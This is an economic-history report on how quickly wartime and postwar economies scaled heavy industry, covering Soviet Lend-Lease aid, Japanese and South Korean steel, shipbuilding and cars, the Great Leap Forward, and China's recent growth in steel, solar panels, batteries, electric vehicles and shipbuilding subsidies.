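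Most of the aid came from the United States under Lend-Lease, which supplied allies without requiring immediate payment. Harrison (2024), in *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945*, values all net imports at 5% of Soviet GDP in 1942 and 10% in 1943 and 1944. Over the war, the United States delivered 427,000 vehicles, 15,000 aircraft, 4.5 million tons of food and 15 million pairs of boots for the army. It also sent 2.8 million tons of steel, almost the same weight of petrochemicals, and machinery worth $1.1 billion.

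In 1942 the Soviet Union spent 101 billion rubles on defence and 73 billion on everything else, and imports supplied 8 billion of the total. Harrison thinks that without those imports the Soviet Union would most likely have lost the war in the east in 1943. Stalin seems to have thought so too, since he told Nikita Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost without Allied aid. Harrison's conclusion is a large one to draw from 5% of output, and it depends on how close the country was to collapse.

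Aid also let Soviet factories concentrate on tanks and guns, which they already made well, because American trucks, food and fuel were arriving in quantity. From 1943 the extra supplies allowed the government to start restoring civilian industry without cutting weapons production. Soviet tank output in the later years of the war thus depended partly on American factories, and a country without such a supplier would have had to divert more of its own workers and steel to its army's other needs.

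## How fast did Japan and South Korea build up heavy industry after the war?

Japan's crude steel output doubled about every five years from 1951 to 1973, and South Korea's doubled about every two and a half years from 1973 to 1980. Most of this steel went into ships, cars, buildings and machines for paying customers, and household consumption rose at the same time. Neither country held back the rest of its economy as much as the wartime powers had.

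### Japan's recovery and the growth beyond it

| Product | Period | Output at start | Output at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | 1946–51 | 0.56 | 6.5 | 17 months |
| | 1951–65 | 6.5 | 41 | 5.3 years |
| | 1965–73 | 41 | 120 | 5.2 years |
| Merchant ships (million gross tons) | 1956–66 | 1.75 | 6.6 | 5.2 years |
| | 1966–74 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 5.9 years |
| Motor vehicles (thousands) | 1950–60 | 32 | 482 | 2.6 years |
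| | 1960–70 | 482 | 5,289 | 2.9 years |
| | 1970–73 | 5,289 | 7,083 | 7.1 years |

The steel figures for 1951 and 1965 come from Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan*, and the 1973 figure comes from Ohashi's *Innovation and Technical Development in the Japanese Steel Industry* (1992). The vehicle figures, which run to 1970, come from *Changes in Production Volume*, a table by JATMA, the Japanese tyre makers' association. The ship figures are from Lloyd's Register, as reported in newspapers, with 1956 from Papers Past's *Japan’s Shipbuilding*, 1966 from The Press' *Shipbuilding* (1967) and 1974 from Papers Past's *Japan Top Shipbuilder*. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume, so they aren't comparable with the deadweight tons of the Liberty ships.

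Japan's steel growth from 1946 to 1951 was recovery. The country had made 6.7 million tonnes in 1939 and about 7.7 million at its wartime peak in 1943, and did not match that peak again until 1953. Because of this recovery, the doubling time was less than two years when measured from 1946 to 1953, but about eight years when measured from 1939 to 1973.

Shipbuilding took even longer to recover. Japan became the world's largest shipbuilder in 1956, when its output more than doubled, but its yards had already built about 1.7 million gross tons of merchant ships in 1944. They had also learned welding and how to assemble hulls from large blocks during the war. Part of the 1950s boom came from converting military yards to civilian use. For instance, the American shipowner Daniel Ludwig leased the naval dockyard at Kure, which had launched the battleship *Yamato*, and built giant tankers there.

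Vehicles are the clearest case of new growth, since Japan had never made more than about 46,000 vehicles a year, mostly trucks, before 1945. This small base inflates the early growth rates. Japan still made only slightly more than 50,000 passenger cars in 1958, according to EBSCO's *Japan Becomes the World's Largest Automobile Producer*. Passenger car sales then rose from 590,000 in 1965 to 2.37 million in 1970, or 32% a year, according to Toyota's *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*.

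The number of vehicles on the road grew more slowly than yearly output in the 1950s, but its growth rate caught up in the 1960s. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Motor Vehicle Statistics of Japan 2013* (2013) counts 225,000 vehicles in 1950, 1.35 million in 1960 and 17.6 million in 1970. On average, the number doubled every 3.9 years in the first decade and every 2.7 years in the second.

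### Priority production: coal for steel, steel for coal

Japan's factories stood largely idle in 1946, though most were still usable. Bombing had destroyed about a quarter of industrial equipment, but wartime investment had added so much that total capacity was still close to its mid-1930s level, according to Okazaki (2026), in *Recovery and Transition of the Japanese Economy after World War II*. A shortage of materials was limiting production. Imports had fallen to 13% of their prewar volume. Output of coal, one of the few resources Japan had at home, fell from 3.6 million tonnes a month in early 1945 to 0.59 million that October.

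The loss of workers was one reason. Koreans, Chinese and prisoners of war had made up more than a third of the miners and about half of those underground, and most left when the war ended. The mines were also in bad condition after years of hasty digging with little maintenance. Output per miner was 69 tonnes in 1946, compared with 177 in 1940. Steelworks ran short of fuel as a result. In the last quarter of 1945 they made 18,960 tonnes of steel out of a scheduled 155,000, according to a newspaper report that the occupation authorities translated in *Economic Series 152* (1946).

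Steelworks therefore lacked coal, and mines lacked the steel they needed for rails, supports and machinery. The economist Hiromi Arisawa proposed concentrating on these two industries first, and the government adopted his plan, the priority production system, in December 1946. The government would send extra coal to the steelworks, send the steel they made to the mines, and repeat the cycle until there was enough of both for everyone else.

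Whether such a loop grows depends on its gain. If a tonne of steel takes *a* tonnes of coal to make, and a tonne of steel in the mines yields *b* extra tonnes of coal, the gain per round is

g = b / a.

In an invented example, making a tonne of steel takes four tonnes of coal (a = 4), and each tonne of steel lets the mines produce ten extra tonnes of coal (b = 10). A thousand tonnes of coal then makes 250 tonnes of steel, which yields 2,500 tonnes of coal. The government can put 1,000 tonnes back into steelmaking and give 1,500 to railways and fertiliser plants, or put everything back and get 6,250 tonnes in the next round. But if the mines are also short of workers, and a tonne of steel yields only three extra tonnes of coal, the first thousand tonnes yields only 750 and coal output shrinks with each round.

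Speed depends on the length of a round as well. With everything put back, the doubling time is

T = r × ln 2 / ln g,

where r is the time one round takes. With a gain of 2.5 and a round of six months, output would double every four and a half months. If a round took two years, the same gain would double output only every eighteen months. The formula assumes that the gain stays constant, which is unlikely for long, because the first steel goes to the mines that need it most and later deliveries run into other shortages.

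The planners had meant to start the loop with imported fuel oil for the steelworks, but it arrived late, so at first they had to divert domestic coal. *Making best use of domestic energy sources* (Nakayama, 2012) reports that in the 1948 fiscal year the coal industry reached 97% of its target and the steel industry 94%. Coal production returned to its prewar level that year, and steel production did so in 1950.

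The policy's subsidies and compensation for losses took about 24% of the government's general budget in 1948 and 30% in 1949. *Downstream Beneficiation Case Study* (Talkin, 2016) reports that subsidies covered 87% of the cost of pig iron and 72% of the cost of steel bars. A state bank also lent the favoured industries money that the central bank created. Wholesale prices rose by 365% in 1946, 196% in 1947 and 166% in 1948. Ohno, in *Postwar Recovery, 1945–49*, attributes this inflation to paying for deficits with newly created money.

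The controls also gave efficient mines little reason to improve. Officials first paid each mine its own costs and later the average cost of its region, so a mine with costs well below average could cover them without improving. Using data on 179 mines, Okazaki found that output per worker stagnated until 1948 at the mines that started above the median, while the weaker mines improved. The better mines began to improve only in 1949, when the government balanced its budget, fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar and abolished most controls. Much of the earlier recovery in coal had come from hiring more miners.

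Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer go further in *The Effectiveness of Economic Controls* (2004), denying that the system promoted growth at all and describing it as a continuation of wartime controls that had not worked either. The production figures can't settle this, because an economy with idle factories and returning soldiers would have partly recovered under almost any policy. Coal does seem to have been the main bottleneck in 1947, so sending steel to the mines was sensible. But the loop between coal and steel mostly used existing capacity, so it is weak evidence of how fast two industries can build each other up from scratch.

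### Steel mills on the coast

After 1951, growth in Japanese steel output came from new capacity. Under the First Rationalization Plan, which ran to 1955, steel firms spent nearly half of their investment on modern rolling mills, which shape steel into sheets and bars. A second plan, which ran to 1960, concentrated on blast furnaces, which make the iron. Blast furnace capacity rose from 3.2 million tonnes in 1951 to 6.8 million in 1957, according to Talkin, a doubling time of about five and a half years. Steel output grew at nearly the same pace, so longer hours and better methods cannot have been the main source of the growth.

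The new plants were modelled on the Chiba works on Tokyo Bay, which Kawasaki Steel began building in 1951 at its own risk. This integrated works turned ore into iron, iron into steel and steel into finished products on a single site. Older steel centres such as Pittsburgh had grown up near coal and ore. Japan had little of either, and by 1970 it imported 99% of its iron ore and 79% of its coking coal. A works on deep water could unload ore from large carriers and load finished steel for export at its own quays. The trade ministry (MITI) helped by designing specialised ore carriers that cut transport costs by a fifth.

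Japanese firms also bought foreign technology, above all the oxygen converter, which engineers in Austria had developed around 1950. The converter blows pure oxygen onto molten iron and makes a batch of steel in under an hour, while the open-hearth furnace took many hours. Ohashi, a steel executive, points out that the American industry had finished most of its expansion before this technology arrived. American firms would have had to scrap working furnaces to adopt it, whereas Japanese firms were building new plants anyway. By 1977 Japan had no open-hearth furnaces left.

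How much the government contributed is disputed. MITI gave tax relief on imported machinery and made permission to expand depend on a firm's efficiency, which pushed companies to build ever larger plants. But in the early 1950s it expected steel to serve mainly the home market, while the companies were already planning to export. In 1960 the government forecast that annual steel output would rise by 48 million tonnes within ten years, but it rose by 71 million. Wartime planning may also have helped. In a second paper, Okazaki (2026) finds that steel plants that had been in a wartime programme to expand capacity still produced more than other plants in 1950, 1955 and 1960.

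### The balance-of-payments ceiling

A shortage of foreign currency limited Japan's growth until the late 1960s. Expanding industry required more imported ore, coal, oil and machinery, which Japan had to pay for with dollars earned from exports. In a boom, imports rose at once, while exports from the new plants came later. The government was committed to an exchange rate of 360 yen to the dollar, so it could not let the yen fall to make imports more expensive and exports cheaper. When Japan's dollar reserves ran low, the Bank of Japan restricted credit, firms postponed investment, and imports fell until the reserves recovered.

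This happened in 1953–54, 1957–58, 1961–62 and 1964. Crude steel output fell by about 4% in 1958 and 3% in 1962, then grew rapidly again the next year both times. The five-year doubling time therefore averages faster booms with short stops. Investment in steel and ships gradually raised the ceiling, because both became major exports. By the late 1960s Japan was earning more abroad than it spent, and the stops ended.

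### South Korea's drive and the Pohang steelworks

South Korea's government announced its Heavy and Chemical Industry drive in January 1973, largely for military reasons. The United States had said in 1969 that its Asian allies should provide for their own defence, and South Korea had no arms industry to match North Korea's. The drive favoured steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. President Park Chung-hee, who had given himself dictatorial powers a few months earlier, also set a target of $10 billion in yearly exports by the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*. The country reached that target in 1977.

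The main tool was cheap credit. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) reports that about half of all domestic credit consisted of "policy loans", at interest rates five percentage points below usual. The favoured industries also got tax breaks and could import machinery and materials almost free of duty.

South Korea started with steel. In 1969 the World Bank and the American Export-Import Bank refused to support an integrated steelworks, and the World Bank concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The government turned to Japan, which had agreed in 1965 to provide grants and loans to settle claims from its colonial rule. Part of this money helped fund a steelworks at Pohang on the south-east coast, and Japanese steelmakers supplied plans, equipment and training.

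| Phase | Construction began | Completed | Months | Yearly capacity after completion (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 1970 | July 1973 | 39 | 1.03 |
| 2 | December 1973 | May 1976 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 3 | August 1976 | December 1978 | 28 | 5.5 |
| 4 | February 1979 | February 1981 | 24 | 8.5 |

South Korea's Pohang steelworks produced its first iron in June 1973, 38 months after groundbreaking. Capacity then doubled about every two and a half years until 1981. The fourth phase took only 24 months, although it added nearly three times as much capacity as the first. The builders already had the harbour, roads and trained crews from earlier phases, so comparing the two overstates how much they had learned. Even at this faster pace and with cheap credit, the expansion still took two years to build.

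South Korea's steel output rose from about 1.2 million tonnes in 1973 to 8.6 million in 1980, doubling about every two and a half years. It nearly doubled again over the next seven years, to 16.8 million in 1987. The 1980 and 1987 figures are from the Economic Policy Institute's *Crude steel production by country, 1980–2013*.

### A shipyard and its first ships at the same time

Hyundai, a construction company that had never built a large ship, broke ground for a shipyard at Ulsan in March 1972. Its founder, Chung Ju-yung, needed foreign loans, and the lenders wanted him to find a customer first. The Greek shipowner George Livanos ordered two tankers of about 260,000 deadweight tons each before the yard was built. Hyundai bought the design from a Scottish shipbuilder, Scott Lithgow, and sent engineers there to train.

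Hyundai built the yard and the ships at the same time. Workers began the first hull in March 1973 while others were still digging the dock around them. In June 1974, 27 months after groundbreaking, the company opened the yard and named both tankers on the same day. Some American yards had built Liberty ships the same way. Building both at once brings the first delivery forward, but work on the early ships is slow and awkward, and the shipbuilder needs a buyer who will accept that risk.

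The 1973 oil crisis wiped out demand for large tankers. Several customers refused to take their ships, so in 1976 Hyundai founded a shipping line to operate them. South Korea's industry survived, and in 2025 its yards completed 19.9 million gross tons, compared with Japan's 10.1 million, according to the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*. South Korea's 2025 total also exceeded what Japan built in 1974.

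### Did the policy cause the growth?

Heavy industry might have grown without the drive, so Lane compares the industries that the government targeted with those it did not. He follows both groups from 1967 to 1986 with an equation of the form

ln y(i,t) = α(i) + τ(t) + β(t) × targeted(i) + error,

where y is the output of industry i in year t. The term α(i) absorbs lasting differences between industries, and τ(t) absorbs anything that affected all manufacturing in a given year. Then β(t) measures how far the targeted industries had pulled ahead since 1972, the last year before the drive.

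Output grew over 100% more in the targeted industries than in the others. Spread evenly over the drive's six years, that is about 12% of extra growth a year. Labour productivity rose more than 15% relative to other industries, so most of the extra output must have come from more workers. Targeted industries also became ten percentage points more likely to hold a comparative advantage in world markets, and industries that bought their products expanded too. Many of these gains appeared only after 1979.

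The method fails if officials picked industries that were about to take off anyway. The lenders' refusals suggest that few outsiders expected this, and the result is similar when Lane adds the same industries in other countries as a further control. He treats Park's assassination in October 1979 as the end of the drive, an event unrelated to how well the industries were doing. But the government had already announced a stabilization programme that April, partly because it was worried about overinvestment, so the end of the drive was not entirely unrelated to their performance. Targeted and untargeted industries also affected each other. Cheaper steel helped untargeted industries, which makes the measured effect too small. Any capital they lost to heavy industry would make it too large, but Lane found no sign that they lost investment.

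The South Korean government backed foreign loans for selected companies, at interest rates far below domestic ones, and concentrated its industrial complexes in nine south-eastern regions. In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, Choi and Levchenko (2021) compare firms in the targeted industries and regions with firms elsewhere. According to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, a firm with the average subsidy had 8.6% higher annual sales growth in the decades after the drive. The advantage lasted for up to 30 years after the subsidies ended.

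A subsidised firm can grow by taking customers, workers and loans from its rivals, so these results don't by themselves show that the country gained. Choi and Levchenko therefore built a model of the whole economy, in which firms learn by producing but cannot borrow enough to produce as much as would be profitable. In the model, South Korea's welfare would have been 3–4% lower without the drive. This gain is worthwhile but small compared with the growth of the subsidised firms, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about learning.

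### Misallocated capital, debt and the crisis of 1979–80

Critics have long argued that the drive wasted capital. A factory-level study by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, covered in the NBER article, found that output and productivity rose faster at factories in the targeted industries and regions, but that capital and labour became less efficiently distributed among them. This offset the factories' productivity gains, so total factor productivity in the targeted groups as a whole did not improve relative to the rest. Cheap credit raised output quickly, but much of the credit went to firms that could not use it best, which is a familiar trade-off when production is increased rapidly.

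Debt was the more immediate danger. South Korea's foreign debt grew from about $2 billion in 1970 to $27 billion in 1980. Then oil prices more than doubled, interest rates rose worldwide, and Park's death brought months of turmoil and a new military regime. In 1980 the economy shrank, consumer prices rose by nearly 29%, and many new machinery plants stood half empty. The government forced several firms to merge or give up product lines.

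Defenders reply that the oil shock, the political crisis and a disastrous rice harvest would have caused a recession anyway, and that the idle plants came into use in the 1980s. Lane adds that early evaluations were done too soon to measure gains that took a decade to appear. In one such evaluation, in 1990, the economist Jungho Yoo argued that the drive may have made South Korea's exports do worse than those of comparable countries. The later evidence makes it hard to call the drive a failure, but it doesn't show that the drive had to be so large or so fast. A country whose export markets had closed in 1980 might have defaulted on its debts before the benefits arrived.

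### Slower than war, for much longer

| Ramp | Years | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, by weight | 1939–44 | 64-fold | 10 months |
| South Korean steel | 1973–80 | 7-fold | 2.4 years |
| Japanese motor vehicles | 1950–70 | 165-fold | 2.7 years |
| Japanese steel | 1951–73 | 18-fold | 5.2 years |
| Soviet steel | 1928–40 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 years |

Japan's vehicle makers took about sixteen years to achieve the 64-fold growth that American aircraft makers achieved in five, but their output kept growing and eventually reached a larger multiple. American steel output barely grew between 1941 and 1944, whereas Japan added new furnaces year after year. Japan's whole economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, doubling every seven to eight years. That growth rate is a better benchmark than any wartime multiplier for the one-year doubling of all physical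 output that AI Frontiers predicts, and it is several times slower than the prediction.

Japan and South Korea also had advantages that an economy at the technological frontier would lack. They could buy proven designs, move workers off farms and sell to much larger foreign markets. Japan's rapid growth in shipbuilding ended when foreign demand fell. In fiscal 1973 the tonnage of new ships was still growing by 16.8%, according to MLIT's *II-(IV) Vessels* (1974), a transport ministry white paper. The following year new orders fell by 72%, and those for export tankers by 88%, according to MLIT's *Chapter 4 Shipbuilding*. Japan still had the docks and workers, but shipowners already had more tankers than they could use.

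## How fast has China expanded steel, cement, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles?

China's steel output doubled about every four years and four months between 2000 and 2010. That was somewhat faster than steel growth during Japan's postwar boom, and China began the decade making more steel than Japan had at its 1973 peak. Chinese output of batteries and electric vehicles has at times doubled in under a year. By 2025, steel and cement output was shrinking, and solar cell output was growing by less than 8% a year. China had tried to industrialize much faster in the Great Leap Forward of 1958–61, which ended in famine.

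### The Great Leap Forward

China made just over five million tonnes of steel in 1957. Mao Zedong wanted 80–100 million tonnes a year by 1962 and 700 million by the mid-1970s, according to Project Syndicate's *China's Excess-Capacity Nightmare* (2009). The 1962 target implied doubling output about every 15 months for five years. China did not pass 80 million tonnes until 1992.

*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the government raised investment from 25% of national income in 1957 to 44% in 1959 and put most of it into heavy industry. In 1958 the government recruited 16.4 million villagers to work in the cities, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957. That year's steel quota was 10.7 million tonnes, double the 1957 output. In September Mao called on the whole population to make iron and steel, and peasants across the country built small furnaces of mud and brick.

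These "backyard furnaces" are the best-known part of the campaign, but Wagner argues in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* that most accounts lump together four different technologies. Useful iron came from small modern furnaces, the larger traditional ones, and some very small furnaces in remote districts where the craft had never died out. The furnaces that untrained peasants built after Mao's appeal mostly failed because running one well took a long apprenticeship, and the government dropped that effort within a couple of months. Premier Zhou Enlai later reported 13.7 million tonnes of pig iron, the raw product of a blast furnace, for 1958. He left out another 4 to 5 million tonnes that steelworks could not use, about a quarter of all the pig iron made that year.

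The CIA's *Communist China* (1971) reports that backyard furnaces were still running in 1960 and making as much pig iron as the major plants. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since the CIA seems to have called all small furnaces "backyard". Wagner also thinks that much of the iron later found rusting was usable and had been left there because nobody could transport it.

China's official steel output reached 18.45 million tonnes in 1960, 3.45 times the 1957 figure, according to *The Development of Mainland China's Steel Industry Since 1958* (1961). This implies a doubling time of 20 months. The CIA estimated that output at the major plants alone rose 2.5-fold, a doubling time of 27 months. Those plants grew this fast by overworking their machines and neglecting maintenance. Soviet advisers left in mid-1960, output collapsed in 1961, and the major plants did not regain their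 1960 level until 1966. Their doubling time from 1957 to 1966 was nearly seven years.

The damage to farming was far worse. The agricultural workforce fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958, and some of the 1958 crop rotted in the fields. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, so the government believed the country had grown 375 million tonnes of grain that year. The later official figure was 200 million. Thinking food was plentiful, the government cut the area sown with grain and raised its purchases from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, even though the 1959 harvest fell by 15%. The grain left in the countryside dropped from 273 kg per person in 1957 to 182 kg in 1960.

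An and colleagues explain why one year's mistake damaged the next harvest too. In their model, food is an investment in the coming year's labour:

h(t) = δ × h(t−1) + c(t).

Here h(t) is a farm worker's physical capacity for work in year t, c(t) is the food the worker eats, and δ is the share of last year's capacity that carries over. If the state takes too much grain after one harvest, hungry workers plant and harvest less the next year. Grain output fell by another 16% in 1960.

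An and colleagues attribute about 80% of the fall in grain output to the seizure of grain and the diversion of labour and land, and 16% to the weather, which the Communist Party blamed for the fall. The later, published version of the study, Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward*, puts the share of those two policies at 61%. An and colleagues cite demographers' estimates of between 18 and 30 million premature deaths, and some later estimates are higher. The state took food and workers from farms that could not spare them, as the Soviet Union had in the early 1930s.

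### Steel and cement

After Mao's death, the government let peasant households farm their own plots and later allowed private and foreign firms to build factories. *14-23 Output of Industrial Products by Region*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, gives national output up to 2010.

| Period | Steel at end (million tonnes) | Doubling time | Cement at end (million tonnes) | Doubling time |
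|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–90 | 66 | 11 years | 210 | 7.1 years |
| 1990–2000 | 129 | 10 years | 597 | 6.6 years |
| 2000–05 | 353 | 3.4 years | 1,069 | 6.0 years |
| 2005–10 | 637 | 5.9 years | 1,882 | 6.1 years |
| 2010 to peak | 1,065 (2020) | 14 years | about 2,490 (2014) | 10 years |
| Peak to 2025 | 961 | falling | 1,690 | falling |

worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) gives the same steel total for 2025, down from 1,005 million tonnes in 2024. By 2025 steel output was 10% below its peak and cement output 32% below.

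China's annual steel output rose by 225 million tonnes from 2000 to 2005, nearly twice what Japan made in 1973, so a low starting point can't explain the boom. Cement output grew by only 14% in 2010, but that increase of 238 million tonnes was larger than China's entire output in 1990.

China's other industries grew alongside steel, whereas the Soviet Union had expanded tank production by taking resources from other industries. Between 2000 and 2010, China's electricity generation tripled and its vehicle output rose almost ninefold. Output of metal-cutting machine tools, which had been no higher in 2000 than in 1978, roughly quadrupled, doubling about every five years. That figure counts machines regardless of quality, and Chinese factories still imported many of their most advanced ones. The economy grew by about 10% a year from 1978 to 2010, doubling roughly every seven years, close to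 Japan's pace in the 1960s. At its 2025 growth rate of 5%, it would double in 14 years.

Steel and cement peaked largely because they are used to add to the stock of buildings and roads, and that stock began growing more slowly. Suppose a country's buildings grow by 8% a year and another 2% need replacing, so construction equals 10% of the stock. If the stock later doubles and its growth slows to 2%, with replacement still at 2%, construction falls to 4% of the larger stock. That is 20% less construction than before, though the country is still adding buildings. In China the change was abrupt because property developers had borrowed heavily and many ran out of money after 2020. OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* puts the fall in Chinese steel demand at 6.9% in 2025 and attributes it to the continuing property slump. Steel output fell by only 4.4%, and mills exported more.

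### Solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles

Newer products grew much faster, from much smaller bases. The solar figures below are rounded from China's solar industry association, the battery figures are from the industry ministry, and the vehicle figures up to 2022 are from the carmakers' association. The 2025 vehicle figure is from the *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). "New energy vehicles" are mostly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

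| Product | Period | Output at start | Output at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules (gigawatts) | 2005–10 | about 0.2 | 11 | 10 months |
| | 2010–15 | 11 | 46 | 2.4 years |
| | 2015–20 | 46 | 125 | 3.5 years |
| | 2020–23 | 125 | 499 | 18 months |
| | 2023–24 | 499 | 588 | 4.2 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries (gigawatt-hours) | 2020–22 | 157 | 750 | 11 months |
| | 2022–24 | 750 | 1,170 | 3.1 years |
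| New energy vehicles (thousands) | 2011–15 | 8 | 340 | 9 months |
| | 2015–20 | 340 | 1,366 | 2.5 years |
| | 2020–22 | 1,366 | 7,058 | 10 months |
| | 2022–25 | 7,058 | 16,524 | 2.4 years |

The battery series starts late because older figures are usually counts of batteries, in which a phone cell counts the same as a car cell. In 2005, nearly all of China's lithium-ion batteries went into phones, laptops and other small devices.

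Growth has generally slowed as these products matured, but not smoothly. Electric vehicle output barely grew between 2018 and 2020, then rose fivefold in two years as cheaper and better models reached the market. Solar output sped up after 2020, when many countries adopted tougher climate targets and then faced an energy crisis. A slowing curve fitted to either series in 2020 would have given forecasts for 2023 that were far too low. The latest figures again point to a slowdown. The statistics bureau reports that output of solar cells, which are assembled into modules, grew by 7.6% in 2025, a doubling time of more than nine years.

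Electric vehicle production grew largely through conversion within an existing industry. The bureau's growth rates imply that output of new energy vehicles rose by about 3.3 million in 2025 and output of all motor vehicles by about 3.1 million, so output of conventional vehicles fell slightly. Total vehicle output in 2025 was 1.9 times its 2010 level. The growth of new energy vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole industry can expand. Batteries are a better example of new capacity, because no older industry had plants that firms could easily convert to make them.

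By 2025 the number of these vehicles on the road was growing faster than yearly output. It reached 44 million at the end of the year, 40% more than a year earlier, while output grew by 25%. Installed solar capacity, which is also a stock, grew by 35%. A stock can keep growing quickly for years after the factories that supply it stop expanding.

### How China expanded so fast

Investment rose from about a third of China's GDP in 2000 to nearly half around 2011. By comparison, Soviet investment in 1937 was about a quarter of output. China could invest this much without repeating the famine because it started from higher farm output, and household consumption kept rising, though more slowly than the economy. Investment is no longer the main source of growth, and contributed 0.8 of the 5 percentage points of growth in 2025.

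Factories and building sites drew workers from the villages, as they had under Mao, but this time farm output had risen first, so people could leave without causing a food shortage. China had 301 million migrant workers in 2025, according to the statistics bureau, which counts rural people who work away from home or in non-farm jobs nearby. Their number grew by only 0.5% that year, and the total population fell by 3.4 million, so industry can no longer count on a growing supply of labour.

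Local governments competed to attract factories. They controlled the supply of land, and often sold it at low prices to manufacturers and high prices to housing developers. They could also steer loans from local banks. Officials' promotions often depended on meeting output and revenue targets (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025, *Industrial Policy Implementation*). When the central government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006–10, twelve provinces did the same in theirs, and Jiangsu set up dedicated banks to lend to shipyards. With so many governments backing the same industry, many plants could be built at once without anyone having to check whether the country needed them all. Barwick and colleagues find a similar spread of small producers in steel, cars and solar panels.

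Dense supplier networks also speed up production. Denain and Rivière write that precision-gear makers work in the same Chinese industrial districts as the firms that assemble and buy robots, so they can change a design and test it quickly. Carmakers had a similar advantage in batteries. BYD, now China's largest maker of electric cars, began as a manufacturer of phone batteries.

Falling costs brought in new buyers. The price of solar modules has fallen by a little over 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Suppose yearly sales rise by ε% when the price falls by 1%. If the price follows a learning curve with exponent b, then

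yearly sales ∝ (cumulative output)^(b × ε).

Output keeps a constant doubling time only if b × ε is at least 1. With a 20% fall per doubling, b is 0.32, so ε would have to be about 3.1. If ε is 2, still a strong response to price, growth slows steadily unless something else adds buyers, as subsidies, climate policies and better products did for solar panels and electric cars. A new use for a product can also raise ε sharply for a while, as when batteries became cheap enough for ordinary cars.

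Steel and cement had no comparable learning curve. Their costs depend heavily on ore, coal and electricity, and a 20% drop in the price of cement would do little to increase construction.

### How long did Tesla's Shanghai plant take to build?

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of Chinese construction speed. Published figures differ because they count between different events.

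| Event | Date | Months from groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla signs an agreement with the city | July 2018 | −6 |
| Groundbreaking | January 2019 | 0 |
| Trial production of cars | September 2019 | 8 |
| First deliveries to the public | January 2020 | 12 |

Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Tesla counts 168 working days from the permits to a finished plant, which is just under eight months at five working days a week. The full time to build, from the agreement with the city to the first deliveries, was 18 months.

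Tesla had several advantages. The city provided a flat site and quick permits, and Chinese banks lent most of the money for the first phase. Tesla installed a simplified version of a production line it already ran in California, so it did not have to design a new car. At first it imported most of the parts, so it did not have to wait for local suppliers. Denain and Rivière think 10 to 12 months from groundbreaking is more usual for a Chinese factory.

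Tesla's plants near Berlin and in Shanghai allow a rare comparison within one company. Tesla announced the Berlin plant in November 2019 and delivered its first cars in March 2022, 28 months later. The Shanghai plant took about a third less time from announcement to first deliveries. That gap is much smaller than the often-quoted figures of eight months for China and two years for the West suggest.

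Production at Tesla's Shanghai plant kept growing after it opened, from roughly 150,000 cars in 2020 to about 950,000 in 2023, by which time Tesla had added a second hall for another model.

### What did the shipbuilding subsidies buy?

China made less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000, and by 2009 it was the largest shipbuilder. The government had set targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015, and the shipyards met both targets several years early. More than 30 new shipyards opened each year at the height of the boom, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea.

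Barwick and colleagues estimated what this policy cost, because the government published no figures for its subsidies. They used data on individual shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to 2014 to estimate each yard's costs of building ships, investing and entering the industry. Chinese costs fell when the policy began, and they treated the part of the fall that other factors didn't explain as the subsidy. They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry from 2006 to 2050 with and without the subsidies.

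China's shipbuilding subsidies in 2006–13 totaled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), equal to nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. About 70% of the money helped new firms enter, mostly through cheap coastal land and easy licensing. The rest lowered the cost of building ships, through support such as cheap steel and export credit, or the cost of investing in existing yards.

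| 2006–13 | With subsidies | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Chinese yards (billion yuan) | 80 | 33 |
| New Chinese shipyards | 143 | 64 |
| South Korea's share of the world market | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share of the world market | 20% | 23% |

China's market share rose by 42% relative to what it would otherwise have been. But only 30% of the extra Chinese output added to the world total. The rest replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. A forecaster who used China's growth to estimate how fast the world could expand shipbuilding would greatly overestimate it.

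Each 100 yuan of subsidy raised the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards by only 18 yuan. Shipowners gained more, about 290 billion yuan from cheaper ships by 2013, but most of them were foreign. Investment subsidies alone would have raised shipyards' profits by 74 yuan per 100 yuan spent, and subsidies for new firms alone by 32 yuan. New firms tended to be small and inefficient, and many stood idle when orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. The number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

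Expanding quickly raised costs. The model assumes that investment costs rise faster than the amount invested, because a yard that expands in a hurry has to use costlier resources. The government paid out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–08, when yards were already near full capacity. In a simulation, giving the same amount for production and investment returned 38% in the boom and 70% in the slump that followed.

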